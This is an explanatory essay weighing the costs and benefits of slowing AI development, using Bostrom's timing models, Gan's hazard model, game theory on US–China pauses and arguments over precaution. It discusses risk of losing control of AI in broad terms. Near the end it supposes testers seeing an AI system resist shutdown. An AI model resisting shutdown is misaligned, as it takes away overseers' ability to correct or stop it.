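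His analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can expect now. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the chance of killing everyone were below 33%.

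The 97% figure, like Jones's limits, comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. It also depends on valuing a small chance of an enormously long life as much as a normal life. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

His later models allow people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Leaving aside a small correction for deaths after a launch, it is better to keep waiting as long as

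yearly fall in risk > yearly chance of dying × chance that the launch would succeed.

The right-hand side is the chance of dying during the year and so missing a good outcome. This applies the earlier break-even test to one more year of waiting. The first three result columns below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last uses the same formula with a different death rate.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 20% and 0.75% of people die each year |
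|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses steadily but not fast. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting barely reduces the risk, and people die in the meantime. With very fast research, most of the safety work can be done in a short delay.

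Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of waiting, though. Because the average person has 40 years left, he gives everyone a one in 40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies 0.75%. People mostly die late in life, so few of those alive today would die during a short delay. If the risk of launching is 20%, another year's wait must lower it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at his death rate, but by only about 0.6 points at the actual rate.

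The correction matters most when safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year. The best wait then rises from eight months to 11 years. If the death rate reaches 1.1% by then as the same people age, the best wait is about eight years. His conclusion that waits should usually be short depends partly on this assumption.

Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the same case, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait from the original eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to zero. If people value each additional year less as their lives get longer, the wait goes back up to 1.1 years. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. A separate breakthrough against aging would reduce what everyone loses by waiting.

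Bostrom also expects a delay to be most useful just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because safety research would progress fastest once they could study the system itself. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for the next twelve months. The best pause at that stage often lasts between a few months and a little over a year. In many cases, it is also better to reach that stage sooner than developers otherwise would.

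This supports Amodei's wish for extra time before the most dangerous systems come into use, but not a general slowdown today. It depends on the burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes. Developers must also be able to study such a system without losing control of it, and must stop when they have said they will.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent. A critic in an online discussion of the paper complained that its calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem and that people would still quote it in favor of speed. Bostrom says that he set aside important considerations, including future generations, and that his results don't support any particular policy on their own.

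### If future generations count fully

Extinction would prevent all future lives, while a short delay would affect very few of them. If the population stayed at its present size for another million years, a one-year delay would deprive people of AI's benefits for about a millionth of all the years they would live. Someone who gives future people full weight should worry much more about the chance that something else destroys humanity during the delay than about the postponed benefits.

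Bostrom's rule for waiting still works when future people count, if the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replaces the yearly chance of dying. Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year and the risk from launching superintelligence is 20%. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by more than 0.08 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 when only living people count. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that when future people count, even very long delays can in theory be best if they make extinction less likely.

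Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that even if humanity gives the future full weight, it could rationally accept a risk of a few percent rather than wait until the risk is zero. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk, which is a reason to be cautious about leaving the decision to them.

Jones finds that the effect of valuing the future more depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the weight on the future rises. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%. In his model, lower death rates make every later generation larger, and those extra people would never exist if society never used AI.

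But a one-year delay would lose only a small part of that gain. With unlimited consumption, longer lives and a risk aversion of 2, the same equations imply that using AI is worthwhile at any risk up to 91%. Under the same assumptions, a one-year delay would break even by lowering the risk from 10% to about 9.55%. The 91% limit is therefore not a reason to reject a short slowdown.

Even a little concern for later generations can lower the break-even. In one version of his 2025 paper, Jones includes one future generation, the same size as the present one, and values each newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This triples the loss from extinction. If the cost of delay stays the same, the break-even in the example about lives falls from 0.37 to about 0.12 points.

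### Growing out of danger, or waiting to learn

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give a reason to hurry that applies even to people who care about the distant future. As Jones summarizes their work, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great dangers but not yet rich enough to spend enough on protection. Faster growth might then be safer because it would shorten this period.

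For example, suppose humanity faces a 0.2% chance of extinction each year until it can afford good protection. If that takes 20 years, the total risk is 3.9%. If slower growth stretches it to 30 years, the risk rises to 5.8%.

This argument works only for dangers that accumulate with time. Gan credits a 2026 paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner with distinguishing these dangers from those that come with technical progress itself. If each more powerful AI system brings a new danger when developers first build it, building the same systems over more years adds no such danger and gives researchers more time to make each one safer. The argument is therefore stronger against slowing the whole economy than against slowing only the most advanced AI.

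Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious result in a 2024 paper on regulating transformative technologies. According to Jones, they show that if such a technology's harms are irreversible, delaying adoption can be best because society can learn about those harms before committing itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 20% chance of doing irreversible harm of 300. Adopting it now has an expected value of 20, so it looks worthwhile. But if waiting a year would reveal whether it is harmful and reduce the benefit to 95, society could wait and adopt it only if it proved safe, for an expected value of 76. If society could instead undo any harm later, with a loss of only 10, adopting it now would have an expected value of 78, and there would be no reason to wait.

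Extinction and a permanent loss of control are the clearest cases of irreversible harm. Delay is less valuable, however, if people can learn about the danger only by using the technology. Governments can partly address this by allowing the use of weaker systems while holding back stronger ones.

Testing AI systems during a delay can also shorten it. In one version of his model, Bostrom lets developers test a system repeatedly and launch it when the results are good enough. Compared with the best fixed launch date, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. A slowdown that ends when systems pass agreed tests could therefore do less harm than one of fixed length, if the tests are informative and governments act on them.

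### What the models leave out

All of these calculations assume that a single decision-maker can choose when superintelligence arrives. In practice, governments would have to enforce a slowdown, and Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong.

Enforcement could concentrate power. Officials would need authority to inspect data centers and stop companies from training new models, and a future government could misuse that authority. If the rules exempted national security, AI work might move from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight. Suppose enforcement adds a 1% chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that this would be half as bad as extinction. The break-even risk reduction in the example about lives then rises from 0.37 to 0.87 percentage points. But racing to build superintelligence could also give lasting power to whichever company or country succeeds first, so only the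 difference between the two dangers counts against a slowdown.

A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, for example by helping to defend against engineered diseases or helping governments avoid wars. The added risk of extinction looks small if the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were right, since their estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear weapons works out at about 0.001 percentage points a year. The added risk could be much larger for disasters that kill millions, or if weaker AI systems already in circulation make biological attacks easier and only stronger ones could provide a defense.

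Finally, a slowdown may be hard to end. When the agreed date arrives, leaders may decide to wait a little longer, and their successors may do the same. Bostrom thinks this is more likely if most of the people in charge are healthy enough to gain from waiting. A campaign that turned the public against superintelligence altogether would make development even harder to resume, and a worldwide ban would leave no country where it could continue.

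Jones's limits can help estimate this danger because they measure the loss from giving up AI forever. With a risk aversion of 2, that loss is up to 29% of the loss from extinction if AI would double life expectancy, and up to 4.9% if it would only raise growth. A 5% chance that a temporary slowdown becomes permanent would therefore raise the break-even risk reduction by up to 1.5 percentage points in the first case and up to a quarter of a point in the second. An expiry date that only a new agreement could extend would make a permanent slowdown less likely, but it might also end the slowdown before the systems were safe.

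## How much risk would a slowdown remove, alone or together with rivals?

In the example about lives, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points. Whether a slowdown would achieve that depends on where the danger comes from, what developers do with the extra time, and whether their rivals slow down too.

### How monthly risks add up

If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% each month, the chance of getting through 30 months without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%. That leaves about a 26% chance of catastrophe.

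When the hazard changes from month to month, it is easier to add the monthly hazards together. If their sum, the cumulative hazard, is H, then

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H),

where e is about 2.718. Thirty months at 0.01 give an H of 0.3, and the formula again gives 26%.

AI Futures Project's suggested cap of 1% a month would therefore still let one company run a 26% risk over two and a half years. It would keep the total risk low only if the dangerous period is short or companies usually stay well below the limit.

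Cutting the hazard also removes a smaller share of the risk when the risk is very high. A 75% risk corresponds to an H of 1.39. Halving every monthly hazard halves H to 0.69 but lowers the risk only to 50%. If the risk started at 2%, the same cut would halve it to 1%.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in using "state hazard" for dangers that accumulate with time and "step hazard" for those that come with each advance. A model that might act against its developers' intentions poses a state hazard, for example, because it has more chances to do so in a year than in a month.

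Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers pass through ten levels of capability. Each advance adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, H, and each month at a level adds 0.01. If they spend one month at each level, H is 0.3 and the risk is 26%. If they spend two months at each level, the hazard from the advances stays at 0.2 but the hazard from time spent at each level doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so H rises to 0.4 and the risk to 33%.

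Merely going slower has made the catastrophe more likely. The ten extra months lower the risk only if researchers use them to cut the hazards by more than a quarter. If they halve the hazards, the risk falls to 18%.

### Gan's model of a slowdown

Gan's model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, a company gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 5% to safety research and 50% to research that makes AI more capable. Computing power doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up the research that produces its successors.

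Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of hazard from then on:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S).

The main inputs are opinions, including AI Futures Project's illustrative risks of 75% at full speed and 40% under its cap. The group also supplies the figures of 18 months for the full-speed period, three leading companies, and one year for China to catch up if American companies halted. It says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment is. Gan adds further assumptions, including that half the danger is state hazard and that three quarters of the danger falls in the upper half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months at full speed.

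The productivity of safety research matters most, and its value here comes from combining two of these opinions. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which lowers H from 1.39 to 0.51. For a year of safety research to do that, each month of it must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve such months reduce H from 1.39 to 0.49, and the waiting itself adds 0.02, for a total of 0.51. Nobody has measured whether a month of real safety research removes 8% of the hazard, 1% or none.

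Gan then asks whether a government could promise both a monthly risk cap of about 1.6% per company and a delay of no more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the combined cap for the three companies, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them 17.2 months. The company would have 30 months: the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's fitted figure, the government can't keep both promises under any policy.

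One policy does keep them if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted estimate. The company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe if productivity is exactly 69% of the fitted estimate, and 2% if it matches the estimate.

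Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, which accounts for the 13% loss of five-year services in the section on the cost of delay. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as the fitted figure implies, the company could stop serving customers for only 7.5 months. The loss would then be 4.1% and the risk 8%.

Both versions require using far more computing power for safety research than the 25% that AI Futures Project suggests. The cap alone would not guarantee a low risk. If the hazard stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The risk is much lower under these policies because the hazard stays well below the cap most of the time.

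### Which kinds of slowdown remove the most risk

Gan also tests versions of the four rules that AI Futures Project proposed, adjusting each so that it delays progress by up to a year. The table shows how many percentage points each would add to or subtract from a 75% risk. The measure in the last row shifts computing power from customers to safety research without slowing anything down.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as fitted | A quarter as productive | No use at all |
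|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| 12-month pause, with the freed computing power used for safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| 12-month pause, with all computing power serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Monthly risk cap | −10.5 | +24.5 | Cannot be met |
| Only older models may help with AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
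| More safety research, no slowdown | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

Safety research reduces risk more than delay does. A company that moved computing power from customers to safety research, without slowing down, would remove over twice as much risk as one that paused for a year and put everything into serving customers.

The risk cap and the rule about older models do badly because they slow development late, when models are most dangerous to keep running. If safety research is weak, a company under these rules keeps running a dangerous model for many extra months and learns little in that time.

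AI Futures Project prefers a late delay because smarter AI systems could help with alignment, a factor the table leaves out. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times more productive with better models, the risk cap removes 65 points, more than any other rule. The two therefore disagree about when to slow down mainly because they make different assumptions about how much help safety researchers get from stronger models.

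The best time for a pause depends on the same assumption. With constant productivity, a 12-month pause works best at the start, where it lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If productivity triples and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete, waiting about nine months is better, but it lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

Few people would start from a risk as high as 75%. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters that Gan cites, gave 25%, and the medians in surveys of researchers are lower still. If all the hazards shrink in proportion to match the 3.75% risk in the worked example, minimum shares would cut that risk to about 0.5%, and the rule about older models would cut it to 3.1%. Both reductions are larger than the 0.37 points needed to break even on lives, but the second, 0.6 points, is less than the 0.73 needed when lost income counts too.

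If safety research is only a quarter as productive, minimum shares would leave a risk of 2.5%, and the rule about older models would raise it to 5.5%. These conversions favor a slowdown because they assume the whole 3.75% comes from losing control of AI during the period in Gan's model.

### A pause when safety research achieves nothing

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing during it. The first AI model is fairly harmless, so a year of waiting adds only 0.03 to the cumulative hazard. The company keeps acquiring chips during that year, so it then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which removes 0.20 from the hazard.

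A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model the company keeps running is already dangerous. If it begins at month 15, the risk rises by 7.7 points.

The benefit of the early pause is doubtful because it comes from rushing afterward. The calculation assumes that an advance is no more dangerous when developers make it quickly. If haste leaves them less time to test each new model, the pause could increase the risk. AI Futures Project has a similar worry about international agreements, because computing power that countries build up but don't use for AI development could lead to very rapid progress once an agreement ends.

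### What one country can do alone

AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. It expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by foreign governments, so in an all-out race China could steal the most dangerous systems soon after the United States built them. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again.

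On these estimates, the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain several years or even decades.

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country, the follower, to Gan's model. The follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halted, the follower would catch up in 12 months. It builds safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

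| Policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk, follower races | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for AI research, follower races | 87% | 97% |
| Leader sets minimum shares for customers and safety, follower races | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, follower races | 29% | 94% |
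| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not given |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | Not given |

A risk cap lowers the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65% but raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%. The cap holds the leader back late in development, which gives the follower time to catch up. Both countries then run very dangerous systems at once.

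In a 12-month pause, the follower's cooperation lowers the risk only from 29% to 27%. Cooperation matters because it allows a longer pause. A leader that stopped alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead, but two countries that both stop can pause for two or three years.

The low figures also hold only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps with some defensive intervention. If it can't, a leader that pauses alone lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Sharing safety research would then lower the risk much further, to 47% if the follower could use half of the leader's progress on safety.

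All these figures start from the same 75% and the same fitted productivity as Gan's other model. They also assume full-speed development takes 18 months. If it takes 36 months, a 36-month mutual pause leaves a 10.3% risk instead of 2.3%, even if the first country to finish ends the danger.

### Why two countries might race anyway

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams tempted to neglect safety because only the first to finish wins. Two countries can face the same temptation even if both would prefer a shared pause.

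*Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates this with invented values. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Here are the expected payoffs, with country A's first:

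| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both advance and get 1.0 each when they could have had 2.5 each by pausing.

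### When a race becomes a problem of trust

The result changes if the countries think advancing is dangerous enough. Suppose both believe that the risk is 50% whenever at least one of them advances, and leave the other values unchanged:

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.3, 1.7 |
| A advances | 1.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7 |

If B pauses, A now does best by pausing too, because a 50% chance of catastrophe outweighs the prize. If B advances, A still does best by advancing. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do the same. With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game once both countries put the risk above 34%. Above 70%, each would do best to pause even if the other didn't.

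The higher the estimated risk of catastrophe, the less a country needs to trust its rival to pause. At an estimated risk of 40%, a country should pause only if it sees at least a two in three chance that its rival will too, while at 50%, a one in three chance is enough.

But both countries have to hold such beliefs. Suppose A puts the risk at 50% and B puts it at 20%. B would get 3.2 by advancing while A pauses, so B advances, and A, expecting this, advances too. Persuading A to worry even more would do little. Evidence trusted by B's own scientists could change both countries' decisions, so the gap between American and Chinese views of the risk is itself an obstacle.

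The 34% threshold depends on how much the governments value control. If they valued it no more than survival, pausing would be the best choice in this example even at a risk of 10%. Governments that agree about the danger can therefore make different choices if one of them values control far more than the others do.

### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, inspections can make a pause worthwhile. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that advances in secret gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes development. An honest country gets 2.5, before paying for inspections. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than honesty if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%.

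The chance of discovering a secret program in time follows the same formula as the risk of catastrophe. If inspectors would uncover the program at a rate of m per month, and the rival has w months to respond, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw). A rival with less time needs more intensive inspections to have the same chance.

The longer a pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to catch up with the leader through a secret program. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later can advance faster. Catching up would take the follower 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

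Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 minus 1.0), so it will pay at most that much for inspections. The inspections needed to deter cheating cost 0.86 at the start and 1.80 after two years. The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and from then on neither country has a reason to stay in the agreement. Other assumptions change this date considerably:

- If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until at least month 31.8. If they cost twice as much, it can't begin.
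- If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement can last only until month 10.9.
- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and an agreement isn't possible at the original inspection cost.
- If the countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last until month 25.5.

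These dates are no more certain than the invented payoffs used to calculate them. When *Agreements Have a Clock* replaces the game's risks with those from its own scenario (2.3% for a 36-month mutual pause and 80% for a race), an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather stay paused than enter a race with an 80% risk, so its threat to resume development doesn't deter the follower from cheating. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make both sides want a pause but also weaken the threat that enforces it.

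The calculation also treats inspections only as an expense. Governments may resist letting foreign inspectors into their data centers because of what the inspectors could learn, and research suggests this is one reason arms control treaties are rare.

The broader point about growing computing power is more robust than any of the dates. That growth is a serious problem for Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China, which would stop AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. A pause that long would need much cheaper inspections or limits on the chips themselves. AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the unused computing power. It also warns about "dark compute", chips that a country keeps outside the agreement and its inspections.

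### How far coordination has progressed

The commitments made so far concern oversight more than speed. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit independent evaluators. AI Futures Project thinks auditors with this kind of access could enforce most of its rules within the United States, so the promise is useful preparation. But evaluators who find that a company is advancing too fast can't make it slow down unless the company or a government has agreed to a limit.

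OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not "any one lab, company, or special interest group". This is a reasonable objection to companies deciding the pace among themselves, but it also leaves OpenAI free to continue until a government acts.

The US government has not imposed a limit. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump and leading technology companies had signed an accord under which the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

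AI Futures Project believes the government could require a slowdown now with little preparation. Its members agree on slowing down aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether to do so today. Their median forecasts for that level of automation range from 2027 to 2030. In the meantime, they propose that companies test a rule that reserves 5 to 20% of computing power for safety research.

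Coordination between countries is at an earlier stage. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, but China has called the American companies' appeals for a slowdown a Cold War tactic. Its suspicion is understandable, since a pause now would preserve the American lead. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, neither of which would require China to accept a pause first.

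## How should a government act when the probability is disputed?

A government that could secure a slowdown would still have to decide whether to begin one, and its advisers might give very different estimates of the risk. It can't postpone the choice until they agree, because development would continue at full speed in the meantime.

### Three estimates and three policies

Suppose a government's advisers disagree about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 if development continues at full speed. Some say 0.1%, some 5% and some 30%. The government is considering three policies:

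- **Full speed** costs nothing and removes none of the risk.
- **Preparation with triggers** means hiring inspectors, passing emergency powers and rehearsing their use. A one-year slowdown begins only if agreed evidence of danger appears.
- **Immediate slowdown** delays development by a year, starting now.

We measure every loss in points, where one point is as bad as a one percentage point chance of extinction. A year's delay causes a loss of 0.7 points, roughly the combined loss of lives and income in the break-even examples. We assume the delay removes a fifth of the risk, whether it starts now or later. Preparation causes a loss of 0.01 points, equivalent to about $1,000 per person if a life is worth $10 million. The agreed evidence has a 10% chance of appearing in time if the risk is really 0.1% (a false alarm), a 50% chance if it is 5%, and an 80% chance if it is 30%.

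| Policy | Loss if the risk is 0.1% | Loss if it is 5% | Loss if it is 30% | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.10 | 5.00 | 30.00 | 4.07 | 5.30 |
| Preparation with triggers | 0.18 | 4.86 | 25.77 | **3.67** | 1.07 |
| Immediate slowdown | 0.78 | 4.70 | **24.70** | 3.96 | **0.68** |

To calculate an expected loss, the government has to decide how likely each estimate is to be right. The table uses 70% for the lowest estimate, 20% for the middle one (5%) and 10% for the highest (30%). With those weights, preparation has the lowest expected loss. An immediate slowdown would do better than preparation if the 30% estimate had more than about a 27% chance of being right and the 5% estimate stayed at 20%. If the government ruled out the 30% estimate, full speed would do best unless the 5% estimate had at least a 36% chance of being right.

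Minimax regret needs no such weights. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best available choice would have. If the risk is 30%, full speed turns out 5.3 points worse than an immediate slowdown. If it is 0.1%, an immediate slowdown turns out 0.68 points worse. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would slow down at once.

A simple precautionary rule compares only the worst outcomes and chooses the least bad. That is also an immediate slowdown, at 24.7 points.

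Changing one assumption can reverse these results. Preparation would have the smallest maximum regret if the triggers worked at least 87% of the time when the risk is 30%. It would also have the smallest if another adviser said that a slowdown would raise the risk from 5% at full speed to 8% by letting a less careful country take the lead. An immediate slowdown could then be 3.7 points worse than full speed, while preparation's largest regret would be 1.86. Minimax regret doesn't depend on how plausible that adviser's view is, so anyone who can add a frightening possibility to the list can change the answer.

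Some measures may be worth taking under almost any rule. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) scored 13 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and ranked them under five rules. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. When they counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, mobilizing institutions fell sharply and containing AI systems already in use came first. These are the researchers' own pilot ratings, but they suggest that a government could begin some preparations before settling its attitude to risk.

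### What a precautionary principle forbids

Governments have adopted weaker and stronger forms of precaution. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they adopted a weaker form, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. If the same rule applied to AI, a minister could not reject a slowdown merely because nobody can prove the danger, but could still reject it as too costly.

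The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. Under that rule, AI developers would have to stop, because nobody can yet prove that superintelligence would be safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action, because regulation creates dangers of its own. A ban on the insecticide DDT protects wildlife but can expose people to malaria. A slowdown could delay cures, or give officials powers that a later government abuses. In the example above, a rule against any policy that might leave more than a 1% chance of extinction would forbid all three policies, since even an immediate slowdown might leave a 24% chance. Sunstein thinks people find the principle's advice clear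 only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

One answer is to reserve precaution for catastrophes, and Sunstein himself has defended a narrower principle of that kind. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that choosing the option with the least bad worst case is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing any other.

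AI risk arguably meets the first condition. But someone with an incurable illness may care a great deal about the gains from AI, and a slowdown that might leave a 24% risk of extinction guarantees very little. So Gardiner's argument favors a slowdown mainly for people who think it would make AI reasonably safe and who could be content without AI's benefits for a while.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

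If future generations count, extinction is such a large loss that even a tiny chance of preventing it could outweigh almost anything else. Suppose the future could hold ten million billion lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would then save 100 million lives in expectation, more than the 31 million that might be lost to a year's delay. Anyone could justify a slowdown by asserting, without evidence, that it would lower the risk by that much. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary robber who has no weapon and instead promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet.

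One defense is to ignore probabilities below some limit. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested a limit of one in 10,000. This was his estimate of a healthy 56-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which he thought was too small for anyone to worry about. But the limit has to apply to the total risk from a danger. A company that ignored a one in 100,000 risk from each of 10,000 training runs would be ignoring a total risk of nearly 10%.

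According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out dangers less likely than one in 100,000 a year. The lowest estimate in the example, 0.1% by 2100, is about one in 74,000 a year, so even that would be just likely enough to include. A danger that likely deserves at least some preparation.

A slowdown needs a much higher risk estimate to be justified without counting future generations. If a year's delay harms people now alive as much as 0.7 percentage points of risk would, and removes a fifth of the risk, it is worthwhile for them once the risk reaches 3.5%. A supporter who puts the risk at 5% or 30% can therefore leave future generations out of the argument, but one who puts it at 0.1% has to include them and should say so.

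### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen thinks people shouldn't attempt these calculations. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee what AI will do to the world, just as nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks that discussing the future at length makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how a society might collapse than how its many parts hold together.

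Cowen doesn't think researchers should ignore safety, and he has funded some alignment work himself. But he believes the period of American dominance and slow technological change that most Americans grew up in is ending anyway, and that AI could at least help with other dangers and prolong the American lead over China. He considers international cooperation unrealistic when countries can't even revive the World Trade Organization. On a podcast described in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he added that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk.

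In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of concluding "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He used the example of an alien starship approaching Earth, and a reader replying to Narayanan and Kapoor also used imagined aliens to make the same point.

Alexander then answers three attempts to rescue the argument. The first is that new inventions almost never kill everyone. He replies that one could just as well count the times a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, and so has a 1% chance. But anyone could shrink that number by thinking of more futures, and the futures needn't be equally likely. The third is that a risk should be treated as zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this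 to the early days of Covid-19, when experts told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans, even though nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone doesn't make AI safe. But his advice to assign a probability of 50% under total uncertainty isn't much better as a general rule, because "AI kills everyone", "AI kills some people" and "AI kills nobody" can't all have a 50% chance. He therefore needs separate arguments for his estimate of a 33% chance of extinction, as he accepts.

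*Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* compares AI to nuclear power. Engineers can tell in advance that a reactor design might melt down, even if they can't foresee how nuclear power will change society over a century. Similarly, testers who see an AI system resist shutdown could recognize the danger without being able to predict AI's long-term effects on society.

Alexander's reply is less effective against Cowen's argument that the present can't last, because that argument concerns the alternatives to AI rather than the probability of disaster. But it is mainly an argument against giving up AI forever, and someone can support a one-year delay while agreeing that the present can't last.

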